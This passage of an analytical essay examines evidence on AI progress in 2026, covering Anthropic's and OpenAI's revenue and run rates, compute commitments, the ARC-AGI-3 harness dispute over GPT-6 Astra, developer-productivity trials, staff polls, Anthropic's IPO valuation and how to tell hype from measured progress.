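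METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in methods, data or compute that would prevent further progress within 12 months. But it had little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders can't judge how close any bottleneck might be.

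## What does revenue growth say about capability?

Anthropic withheld most of METR's evidence about its unreleased models, but it had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public in November 2026. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls revenue his favourite "benchmark" because it is the hardest to game. If companies pay more for AI, they are probably getting more useful work from it. But revenue also rises when more people start using an existing model, and if prices fall, it can stay flat while models improve.

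### Revenue since 2023

The best source on revenue is Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company publishes for investors before a share sale. US rules require an outside auditor to check the yearly accounts in a prospectus, but not the quarterly ones. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from its own statements and from unnamed people who spoke to journalists.

The table shows booked revenue, meaning sales made in the period. Anthropic's figures come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) and, for the latest quarters, Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). OpenAI's come from Reuters, via Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Closing In On OpenAI?* (2025), and from Bloomberg, via The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

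| Period | Anthropic | Type of figure | OpenAI | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | Audited yearly accounts | – | – |
| 2024 | $386 million | Audited yearly accounts | $3.7 billion | Press report |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | Audited yearly accounts | over $12 billion | Company projection made that year |
| January–March 2026 | $4.73 billion | Prospectus, by subtraction | – | – |
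| April–June 2026 | $11.56 billion | Prospectus | about $6.7 billion | Implied by press report |
| July–September 2026 | $16.96 billion | Prospectus | $10 billion | Press report |

Anthropic's revenue grew 9.4-fold in 2024 and 11.9-fold in 2025. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue grew 144% in the second quarter of 2026 but only 47% in the third. Over a full year, the second quarter's pace would multiply revenue by 36 and the third quarter's by 4.6. OpenAI's revenue, which had been growing more slowly, grew by nearly 50% in the third quarter.

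### Run rate, booked revenue and sales through partners

Headlines usually give the run rate, which is a recent period's sales scaled up to a year. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by use by 13, then adds 12 times its monthly subscription income, according to one unnamed person cited by Reuters Breakingviews (quoted in Willison, 2026). A company with $1 billion of usage sales in those 28 days and $200 million of monthly subscription income would have a run rate of $15.4 billion. If one customer temporarily spends more during the 28 days, the run rate includes that extra spending 13 times.

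Anthropic's early run rates below come from the same Reuters and CNBC reports. Amodei gave Patel the figure for the end of 2025, and the company's later statements appear in Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. The OpenAI figures come from Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* (2025), Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

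| Date | Anthropic's run rate | OpenAI's run rate |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | nearly $1 billion (press report) | – |
| May 2025 | $3 billion (press report) | – |
| End of 2025 | $9–10 billion (Amodei) | $20 billion (Altman's forecast) |
| February 2026 | $14 billion (company) | – |
| May 2026 | $47 billion (company) | – |
| Early September 2026 | – | on track to pass $40 billion (company) |
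| End of September 2026 | $71 billion (company) | about $50 billion (press report) |
| End of October 2026 | $81 billion (company) | – |
| End of November 2026 | – | about $50 billion (press report) |

When sales grow quickly, the run rate (current sales, annualized) is much higher than revenue for the year just ended. If sales grow smoothly tenfold a year, the year's revenue is (1 − 1/10)/ln 10, or 39%, of the year-end run rate. Amodei told Patel that revenue had grown from zero to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9–10 billion in 2025. The audited figures are 41%, 39% and about 48% of these amounts, so he was almost certainly giving run rates. The tenfold growth was real, but anyone who took $9–10 billion as 2025 sales would overestimate them by about a factor of two.

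The gap between run rate and annualized quarterly revenue narrows as growth slows. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue times four is $68 billion, only 4% below its run rate at the end of September.

The two companies also count sales through cloud providers differently. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for Claude, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain sales through partners such as Microsoft. Both methods can be legitimate. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that the choice depends on which company controls the relationship with the customer and is responsible for delivering the product.

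Anthropic's revenue would be about 6–10% lower if counted by OpenAI's method, according to Axios's unnamed source. Its third-quarter revenue would then be $15.3–15.9 billion, still more than one and a half times OpenAI's. The choice of method hardly affects growth rates unless the share of sales made through cloud providers changes a lot.

### Customers, use and price

For a company that charges by the token, revenue is the number of customers times the tokens each one uses times the price per token. Capability can affect all three, but each can also change when capability doesn't. The table shows an imaginary company and two ways its next year could go.

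| | Customers | Tokens per customer | Price per million tokens | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 1,000 | 10 billion | $10 | $100 million |
| Same model, wider use | 4,000 | 25 billion | $10 | $1 billion |
| Better model, lower price | 1,000 | 20 billion | $5 | $100 million |

In the second row, revenue grows tenfold although the model hasn't changed, because four times as many firms have signed up and each has extended the tool to more of its staff. In the third row, the model's time horizon has doubled. Customers hand over tasks that are twice as long and use twice as many tokens, but competition has halved the price per token, so revenue stays flat. Someone who used revenue to measure capability would conclude that the model had improved greatly in the second row and not at all in the third.

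The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic has a net revenue retention rate of about 900%. This means that for every $100 customers spent a year earlier, the same group, including those who left, now spends about $900. Total revenue over the previous 12 months rose about 13-fold. If both figures cover the same customers and periods, existing customers account for roughly 70% of current revenue, and most of the growth came from their heavier use.

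Anthropic also reports that the number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from over 950 to over 11,900. This count partly measures the same thing, because a firm that used to spend $20,000 joins the group when its bill grows ninefold.

Price cuts explain little of Anthropic's slowdown. Contractual discounts and lower prices on new models cost it about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan. Without them, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%, still far below the previous quarter's 144%.

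PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users, only slightly more than in the previous quarter. A near-50% rise in revenue must therefore have come mostly from businesses, advertising or higher spending per subscriber. OpenAI has also cut prices aggressively, which hides some of the growth in use. If the average price had fallen by 20%, a 50% rise in revenue would mean use had grown by 88%.

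The supply of chips limits revenue too. Anthropic writes in its filing that "customer demand exceeds available compute", according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). A company in that position can increase its revenue only by getting more chips, raising prices or using less computing power per request. Its revenue growth therefore depends partly on how fast data centres open.

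Revenue is also weaker evidence of usefulness if a company sells below cost. Anthropic's spending on compute fell from 201% of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% a year later, so its customers now pay well over the full cost of its compute. OpenAI lost $10.9 billion on operations in the third quarter, spending about two dollars for each dollar it earned. Much of that spending presumably went to research, but a company with such losses could also be charging customers less than it costs to serve them.

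Some customers' purchases are weak evidence of Claude's value in ordinary work. Anthropic estimates that 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) says these customers probably included other AI developers training their own models on Claude's answers. Five customers provided about 25% of revenue, so a decision by one of them could noticeably change quarterly growth.

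### Slow adoption or missing abilities?

Judging by what Anthropic's customers spend, diffusion (the spread of a technology into use) looks wide but shallow. According to Financial Express, more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, spend at least $100,000 a year on Claude. That threshold is less than the cost of one experienced engineer. Across all customers, only about 250 spend $10 million or more.

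Amodei expects revenue to lag behind capability. He told Patel that trillions in revenue might start coming one or two years after powerful AI exists, or perhaps as many as five, though he doubted it would take that long. In his example, an AI system might discover a cure quickly, but companies would still have to test it, manufacture it, get it approved and deliver it, and even the Covid vaccines took about a year and a half to reach everyone.

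Even in his slow case, powerful AI arrives in 2028 with revenue in the low hundreds of billions of dollars, and revenue reaches trillions by 2030. Anthropic and OpenAI had a combined run rate of about $130 billion by late 2026, so they could reach the low hundreds of billions in 2027 if growth continues. That would show fast adoption of models that fall short of powerful AI, but not how quickly companies would adopt powerful AI itself.

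Patel thought people used diffusion as an excuse for missing abilities, and his best evidence came from his own work. For years he had tried to build tools for jobs that involve only reading and writing text, such as picking the best clips from an interview transcript. The models did what he called a seven-out-of-ten job, but he couldn't teach them to improve over several months as he could an employee, so he still hired people. He had no legal department or procurement process to slow him down, so at least in his case, the obstacle was what the models could do.

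Amodei partly agreed, saying that unreliable computer use was one thing holding back deployment, although scores on OSWorld, which tests how well models operate a computer, had risen from about 15% to 65–70% in 15 months. He doubted that learning on the job was essential, since a model can read a million words of background before starting a task. But unreliable computer use is a limit on capability that faster procurement wouldn't fix.

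Patel also questioned whether people can tell when AI is helping. He cited a study in which experienced software developers felt more productive with AI but had about 20% less finished work accepted. If many customers made the same mistake, revenue could grow for a while without any gain in useful output. That would undermine Todd's case for using revenue as a benchmark. Amodei answered that Anthropic was under too much commercial pressure to fool itself. His answer applies more to Anthropic than to its customers, though a customer whose bill has grown ninefold also has a strong reason to check what it is getting.

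The same ninefold growth is relevant to the diffusion dispute. Existing customers had already signed a contract and put Claude through at least some legal and security checks, so delays in first adoption can't explain why they spent so much less a year earlier. Either they were slow to extend Claude to more staff, or better models could take on more of their work. Comparing the same teams' spending just before and after a new model's release would help separate these explanations, but the published figures aren't that detailed.

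Total AI revenue of $130 billion is only about 0.3% of the world's wages, which Patel put at more than $50 trillion a year. That share could understate how much work AI does, because AI can be much cheaper than a person. Todd gives the example of an hour-long coding task that costs $0.30 with Claude and $30 with a human programmer. If every dollar of AI revenue replaced work at that ratio, AI would already be doing a quarter of the world's paid work. That hasn't happened, so most spending must go on failed attempts, tasks where AI saves little, or work that nobody would have paid a person to do.

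### Can revenue stand in for a capability index?

Total AI revenue can grow at an increasing rate even if no single company's growth speeds up. Todd found that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and the total grew faster because Anthropic had become a larger part of it.

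Suppose one company starts with $10 billion in annual revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with $1 billion and grows tenfold a year. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed.

Todd therefore wanted to see whether Anthropic would keep growing tenfold a year after overtaking OpenAI or slow to OpenAI's rate. In the third quarter of 2026, the two companies grew at almost the same pace, and their combined revenue rose at an annual rate of about 4.7-fold, the same as in 2025. This suggests that the acceleration of early 2026 didn't last. Anthropic's run rate rose another 14% in October, a rate of about 4.9-fold a year. At that rate, it would still pass $100 billion by the end of December. Its run rate could therefore grow roughly tenfold for a third calendar year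 in a row, even though most of the growth came in the first half.

AI Futures, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, uses a more exact rule: revenue rises about tenfold for every 15 points gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best models have gained about 14 points a year, so by this rule revenue should grow about 8.6-fold a year. The table compares that rate with revenue growth in the year to the third quarter of 2026, assuming OpenAI's revenue tripled.

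| | Revenue growth in a year | Index points per tenfold rise in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures' rule | ×8.6 | 15 |
| Anthropic | ×12.3 | 13 |
| OpenAI | about ×3 | 29 |
| Both together | about ×5.7 | 19 |

The rule fits Anthropic fairly well but overestimates growth at OpenAI and in the two companies' total. Using it to estimate progress from revenue growth would give 16 index points for Anthropic and seven for OpenAI, although both companies were selling some of the best models available. The combined figure is the better test because customers switching from one company to the other don't affect it. Even that figure can't show that the link between revenue and the index is stable, because almost anything that grew steadily over these years would appear to rise with the index.

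Changes in pace are more informative, and those in revenue and capability don't match. Anthropic's sales growth slowed sharply in the third quarter of 2026, while METR was finding that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as before. One reason is that customers can't buy unreleased models. Another is competition. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with rivals'. He says people disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and Anthropic's terms for keeping customers' data discouraged some of them from using its Fable model. He also mentions claims that business use dips in summer.

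If Mowshowitz is right, one company's revenue depends largely on how good its models are compared with others on sale, so it could rise or fall whether or not models are improving overall. Revenue is therefore useful evidence that AI has become good enough to pay for, but a poor way to tell whether capability sped up or slowed down in a particular year.

### Why $800 billion of revenue could bankrupt a company

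Revenue also matters because it pays for the next round of compute. Amodei gave Patel an example of the risk in buying compute based on a revenue forecast. At the start of 2026, Anthropic had a run rate of about $10 billion. If that grew tenfold a year, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. A company that trusted this forecast would order $1 trillion of compute a year for five years, $5 trillion in total, and would have to place the order a year or two ahead.

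Amodei said that if revenue then came to only $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. The table shows how small a forecasting error would bankrupt it.

| What happens | Revenue at the end of 2027 | Shortfall against a $1 trillion bill |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue grows tenfold a year | $1 trillion | none |
| Revenue grows 8.9-fold a year | $800 billion | $200 billion |
| Revenue grows fivefold a year | $250 billion | $750 billion |
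| Tenfold growth comes a year late | $100 billion | $900 billion |

The $800 billion case is less hopeless than Amodei made it sound. Revenue would need to grow only 25% in the following year to cover the bill, and lenders might provide the missing $200 billion to a company that had just grown almost ninefold. The company might also rent out chips it didn't need. But this calculation leaves out salaries and every other cost, and $200 billion is more than the $147 billion in cash, investments and credit that Anthropic had at the end of September 2026. If demand for AI had been disappointing everywhere, few lenders would take the risk, and other companies would be trying to rent out their chips too. The shortfalls in the last two rows would ruin almost any company.

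Patel thought this caution was hard to reconcile with Amodei's forecasts. A developer that expected a country of geniuses within one to three years should want all the compute it could get, because the geniuses could start their own companies if existing firms were slow to hire them. It seemed to him that Anthropic was ordering compute like a company that expected trillions in revenue only in ten years. But Amodei put the chance of such an early date at only 50%, which explains much of the caution. A company that ordered as if the early date were certain would have a large chance of failing, even if his odds were right.

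Anthropic's contracts are far smaller than those in the example. NDTV Profit reports commitments of $900.9 billion, with about $452 billion due before the end of 2030 and $71 billion due in the 12 months from September 2026. At October's run rate of $81 billion, Anthropic could pay the first year's bill even if its sales stopped growing, but it would have little left for salaries and other costs. If the $71 billion is part of the $452 billion, the rest averages about $117 billion a year through the end of 2030, or 1.4 times October's run rate.

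Anthropic is at risk because its costs are more fixed than its income. Muppidi and Hirsch point out in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that Anthropic must pay for contracts it can't cancel whether or not it uses the computing power, while many of its customers can cut their spending at any time. Anthropic can leave its contract with SpaceX from 2027 with 90 days' notice, but its $110 billion deal with Amazon runs until 2036.

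Ordering too little compute is also expensive. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5 billion of compute at short notice, which cost significantly more than capacity under its long-term contracts. It gave this as the main reason for its operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before.

### From a revenue shortfall to a capability slowdown

A revenue shortfall wouldn't immediately slow capability progress. In Amodei's simplified model, a company has already bought $100 billion of compute for the year, and every $50 billion of it used to serve customers brings in $150 billion of revenue. Any compute not needed to serve customers goes to training and research.

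| Revenue | Compute used for customers | Compute left for training and research | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 billion | $30 billion | $70 billion | −$10 billion |
| $150 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| $210 billion | $70 billion | $30 billion | $110 billion |

When demand is lower than expected, the company loses money but has more chips for training, so its next model might even be better. The damage comes when it next orders chips, because it has less money and investors are less willing to provide more.

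An AI developer that spends a fixed share of its revenue on training needs revenue to grow about 3.4-fold a year to keep its training compute growing fivefold a year. This assumes that chip performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue was growing faster than that 3.4-fold rate in the third quarter of 2026. If revenue growth fell to twofold a year, training compute could grow only threefold a year, unless investors paid the difference or the developer used a larger share of its chips for training.

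Less compute would mean slower progress, which could reduce revenue further, so the loop that funds scaling while revenue grows quickly could also make a slowdown worse. Patel argued that a developer that stopped training new models would lose its profit margin within a couple of months, because customers would move to a better model. If every developer slowed down together, customers would have less reason to switch, but free or cheap models would catch up and push down prices.

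Anthropic warned investors in its IPO filing, "We do not expect our revenue will continue to grow at comparable rates", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Companies routinely include such warnings. Revenue could also grow much more slowly than it did in early 2026 and still support fivefold growth in compute.

OpenAI is more exposed. EconoTimes reports that its run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged in two months, and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its internal projections, the same percentage shortfall as in Amodei's example. Two months are too short to establish a trend, and a price cut can hold revenue flat while use grows. But OpenAI was already spending about twice what it earned, so it depends on investors to pay for more compute. How fast its training runs can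 grow over the next two years therefore depends partly on whether those investors still believe its forecasts.

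## How can hype be told from progress?

A claim is hype to the extent that it goes beyond the measurements available when someone made it. Others can check a claim against this definition, which makes it more useful than the common practice of calling a claim hype simply because one doubts it. This matters to the investors who will decide whether to pay for OpenAI's next training runs, because they have to judge forecasts and test scores that come mostly from companies with something to sell.

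By this definition, whether a claim is hype depends on how well the evidence available at the time supported it, not on whether it later came true. Pessimistic claims can be hype too. The reports of a pretraining wall in 2024 had some evidence behind them, but the conclusion that AI would stop improving went well beyond that evidence.

### The internet that doubled every 100 days

In the late 1990s, executives and officials often repeated the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. In a message reposted by Lee (2010) in *off-topic*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko linked the claim to the telecoms company WorldCom and its network business UUNet. At that rate, traffic would grow about 12.6-fold a year. In October 1998, Odlyzko and his colleague Kerry Coffman published estimates showing that it was only about doubling each year. The table compares their later figures for the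 main US networks with growth at the claimed rate.

| December | Estimated traffic (terabytes a month) | If traffic had doubled every 100 days from 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 16 | – |
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 236,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |

The claimed rate was once accurate. Between the end of 1994 and the end of 1996, internet traffic grew about 92-fold, doubling every 112 days. People kept quoting the figure after growth had slowed, so a statement that was true in 1996 had become hype by the end of 1998. In March 2000, the chairman of the London Internet Exchange still said that its traffic doubled "every hundred days or so", although the exchange's own statistics for the previous year showed that doubling had taken more than 200 days. By the end of 2000, the claimed rate would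 have overestimated internet traffic more than a thousandfold.

CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, blames a lack of data for the spread of the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 90 days. Public figures ended in 1995, when the government-funded network NSFNET closed, and private operators kept theirs secret. Financial markets believed the claim, although simple arithmetic could have exposed it. At that rate, traffic would grow 16-million-fold in six years. CAIDA calculated that 500 million people would have had to use fast connections around the clock to produce that much traffic, at a time when most users had slow modems and went online for about an hour a day.

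The exaggeration was expensive. A company that built enough capacity for one year of growth at the claimed rate had enough for more than three and a half years at the real rate. The Nasdaq share index lost over three-quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002, and parts of the telecoms industry had far more capacity than they could sell. Traffic kept growing, and towards the end of the decade Odlyzko still put its growth at 50–60% a year.

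The quoted growth rate was wrong, but internet traffic did grow exponentially, and investors still lost fortunes. The crash did not mean that the internet had stopped growing, nor did the growth in traffic justify the share prices. The same could happen in AI. In Amodei's example, a developer could go bankrupt after its revenue had grown almost ninefold in a year.

Unlike internet traffic, which is measured in bytes, AI capability has no natural unit, so people can exaggerate or understate it by choosing which test result to quote.

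### One model with two scores

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", Axios reported. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can learn any skill a person can. One of Astra's most widely quoted results came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games without instructions, where the model has to discover each game's rules and goal by trying things out. Software called a harness shows the model the state of the game and passes on its moves.

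ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 test, tried Astra with two harnesses and six levels of reasoning effort. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives all 12 scores and the cost of each run.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
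| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models, and a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI built for its own models to preserve their hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. Astra did better with the Provider Adapter at the lowest reasoning setting than with the Standard harness at the highest.

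Both scores are correct, but the 62.7% is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, while the 99.9% is closer to what a customer can get from Astra with OpenAI's own tools. OpenAI had argued for testing with such tools in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's harness. OpenAI's complaint is reasonable, since a person playing the game would also remember what they had just been thinking. ARC Prize replies that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions.

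Comparing scores from different harnesses was misleading. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including the outlet's own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9%, obtained with OpenAI's settings, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. That comparison suggests a gain of 92 points, but the gain on the Standard harness was 55. If OpenAI's settings would also have tripled Sol's score, the gain with those settings was about 77 points. The advance was very large in either case, but mixing the harnesses exaggerated it.

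The result also contradicted ARC Prize's sceptical expectation that AI would need many more moves than people to learn a game. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calling it "the best model we've ever tested". But ARC Prize also wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. The slogan about an AGI era therefore went beyond what this test measured.

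### What people report about their own work

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) is a METR study that tested how well people who use AI every day can judge how much it helps them. The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average, and paid them $150 an hour. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose the tasks on which AI was allowed.

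The programmers defined their tasks before the draw, so AI couldn't make them look more productive by leading them to write longer code or split one job into several. They completed 246 tasks, averaging about two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

| Effect of allowing AI on the time a task takes | |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
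| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

On a task that would take an hour without AI, the programmers thought they had taken 48 minutes with it, but they had taken 71. The error is understandable because they did each task only once, either with AI or without it, and so couldn't compare the two times. Patel seems to have had this trial in mind when he told Amodei that people misjudge AI's help, although the trial measured time per task, not the amount of work accepted.

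Sceptics could easily exaggerate this result too. The 95% interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, and the result applied to experts using early-2025 tools on large projects they already knew very well. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust lesson than "AI slows down developers".

By 2026 the second lesson was out of date. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the trial with newer tools, 57 programmers and over 800 tasks. Ten of the original programmers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect, but METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than these estimates. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30–50% of those who took part held back tasks for the same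 reason. The trial therefore missed much of the work on which AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which made people choosier.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed programmers up, but that trials comparing work with and without AI have become unreliable. As the tools improve, fewer programmers will agree to work without them, which makes the benefit harder to measure.

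Surveys avoid this problem but bring back the original one. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 and asked separately about the speed and value of their work. The median answers were that AI made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. A researcher might use AI to build a chart in minutes instead of a day, but the chart may not matter much to the project. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Seven people claimed at least tenfold gains. METR could inspect the published work of two of them, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains.

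Anthropic's staff have reported larger gains with each generation of models. The figure for Opus 4.5 comes from its system card, which wunan discusses on the forum LessWrong, and the last two figures come from The Indian Express.

| Model in use | Self-reported gain | Kind of survey |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | twofold (median), over threefold (mean) | fewer than 20 people |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about fourfold | Slack poll of 130 people |
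| Claude Mythos 5 | about sixfold | informal poll |
| Best internal model, October 2026 | about 12-fold | informal Slack polls |

METR estimated that the company as a whole was improving its models only about twice as fast as before. Infobae gives two of METR's reasons for treating the polls as very weak evidence: people answered with little effort, and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. The 12-fold poll figure and METR's estimate could both be right. If AI made people 12 times as fast at tasks that took up half their time, and no faster at the rest, they would finish their whole job about 1.85 times as fast. The rise from twofold to 12-fold is better evidence than any single figure in the table, but the polls used different groups of people, so the rise can't give a reliable growth rate.

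Surveys can also support claims that AI does too little to worry about. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk from automated research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic based this mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, but found the survey inadequate and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no.

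Measuring output instead of asking people helps tell hype from progress only if the measure is the right one. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* describes a Harvard study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton, who analysed records from over 700 software companies up to March 2026. After companies introduced AI agents, they produced 30% more lines of code, but the rate at which they finished planned tasks and features did not change significantly. People had to review the additional code, and the time from submitting a change to adopting it rose by 49%. A company that cites only how much code AI writes may therefore be measuring only the part of the process that improved.

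### What share prices measure

Estimates of Anthropic's value changed far more in seven weeks than any measure of its models did. This suggests that investors' judgement may be no more reliable than a staff poll, even though investors lose money when they are wrong. The IPO price comes from WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) and the rest from The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

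| Date in 2026 | Value of Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Early October | up to $2 trillion (prospective buyers) |
| Later in October, after a briefing on its finances | $1.4–1.5 trillion (prospective buyers) |
| After 5 November | $1.2–1.3 trillion, or $1.1 trillion for some buyers |
| 18 November, at the IPO price of $83 | about $1.5 trillion |
| 19 November, highest price of the day | over $2 trillion |
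| 19 November, at the close | $1.8 trillion, or $1.3 trillion counting only existing shares |

Even the closing value depends on which shares are counted. The higher figure includes shares that employees and others have a right to receive later.

On 5 November, METR published its evidence that Anthropic's progress had sped up. The Nasdaq 100 index fell 6.4% the same day, and buyers then lowered their estimates of Anthropic's value. The price of a company reflects the profit investors expect and the return they demand for taking the risk. In the simplest model of a share price,

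value = next year's profit / (r − g)

where r is the yearly return investors demand and g is the rate at which they expect profits to grow for ever. Suppose they expect $60 billion of profit next year and 4% growth after that. If they demand a return of 7%, the company is worth $2 trillion. At 9%, it is worth $1.2 trillion. This invented company loses 40% of its value, about as much as Anthropic did on paper between early October and early November, although nothing about its technology or profits has changed. Competition can also separate value from capability, because a better model earns little if rivals offer an equally good one for less.

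Some of the demand for Anthropic's shares had little to do with AI models. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) cites an estimate that index funds, which buy shares automatically to match a market index, would take up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year. It also quotes an analyst who thought some buyers simply didn't want to miss out. The reasons for the earlier sell-off also had little to do with the models. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026), a reprint of a CBS report, lists the debt behind new data centres, the prospect of tougher regulation after the US midterm elections, and Jensen Huang's sudden departure from the chip maker Nvidia.

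If Anthropic's shares halved in 2027, that would be ordinary for a listing of this size and very weak evidence of a plateau. Before trading began, one market analyst called the week "a referendum on AI", but Sam Grelck of Truist, an investment adviser, told CBS that he wouldn't view the listing as a verdict on AI. Truist looked at 32 of the biggest listings and found that more than half of the companies lost at least 50% of their share price at some point in the first year.

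A share price is better evidence of how much compute a company can buy. Anthropic raised about $107 billion from the listing and a private sale of shares. It owed $71 billion for computing over the next 12 months, so it had raised enough to pay for a year and a half at that rate. A much lower share price would have left it with less to spend on later training runs.

### Checking two claims from November 2026

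To help test any claim about AI progress, readers can ask who measured it, on what scale, how much the result cost, which earlier trend it is being compared with, and who gains if people believe it.

After METR's assessment of Anthropic, Zvi Mowshowitz made an optimistic claim about the speed of progress, though he finds the prospect alarming. He wrote that a "naive extrapolation" put the world perhaps less than a year from full recursive self-improvement. Constantin reports a sceptical claim from Stanford's AI100 panel, which wrote that "AI is not yet paying its way".

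| Question | Full self-improvement within a year | AI is not yet paying its way |
|---|---|---|
| Who measured it? | METR measured the recent speed-up, but nobody has measured the time remaining | The panel relied on economic statistics and company returns |
| On what scale? | Scores on well-specified tasks | National output and profits |
| At what cost? | Anthropic hasn't published what its research agents cost | Investment larger than in earlier technology booms |
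| Against which trend? | Progress from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been unusually slow | No comparison with earlier AI returns |
| Who gains? | People who want AI development stopped, and companies seeking investors | Critics of AI spending, though the panel has no product to sell |

Part of the evidence for the first claim is strong, because METR had good access to Anthropic's data and Anthropic was less prone to exaggerate than one might expect. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found the company's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration".

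But METR measured a faster pace on well-specified tasks. Full self-improvement would also require AI to do the whole job alone, which Anthropic's models had not done for any research task in its data. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's figures on research automation and put near-full automation at the end of 2027, more than a year away. Mowshowitz called his own figure naive and listed ways it could be wrong, so it is a fair warning about a possibility, but repeating it as METR's finding is hype.

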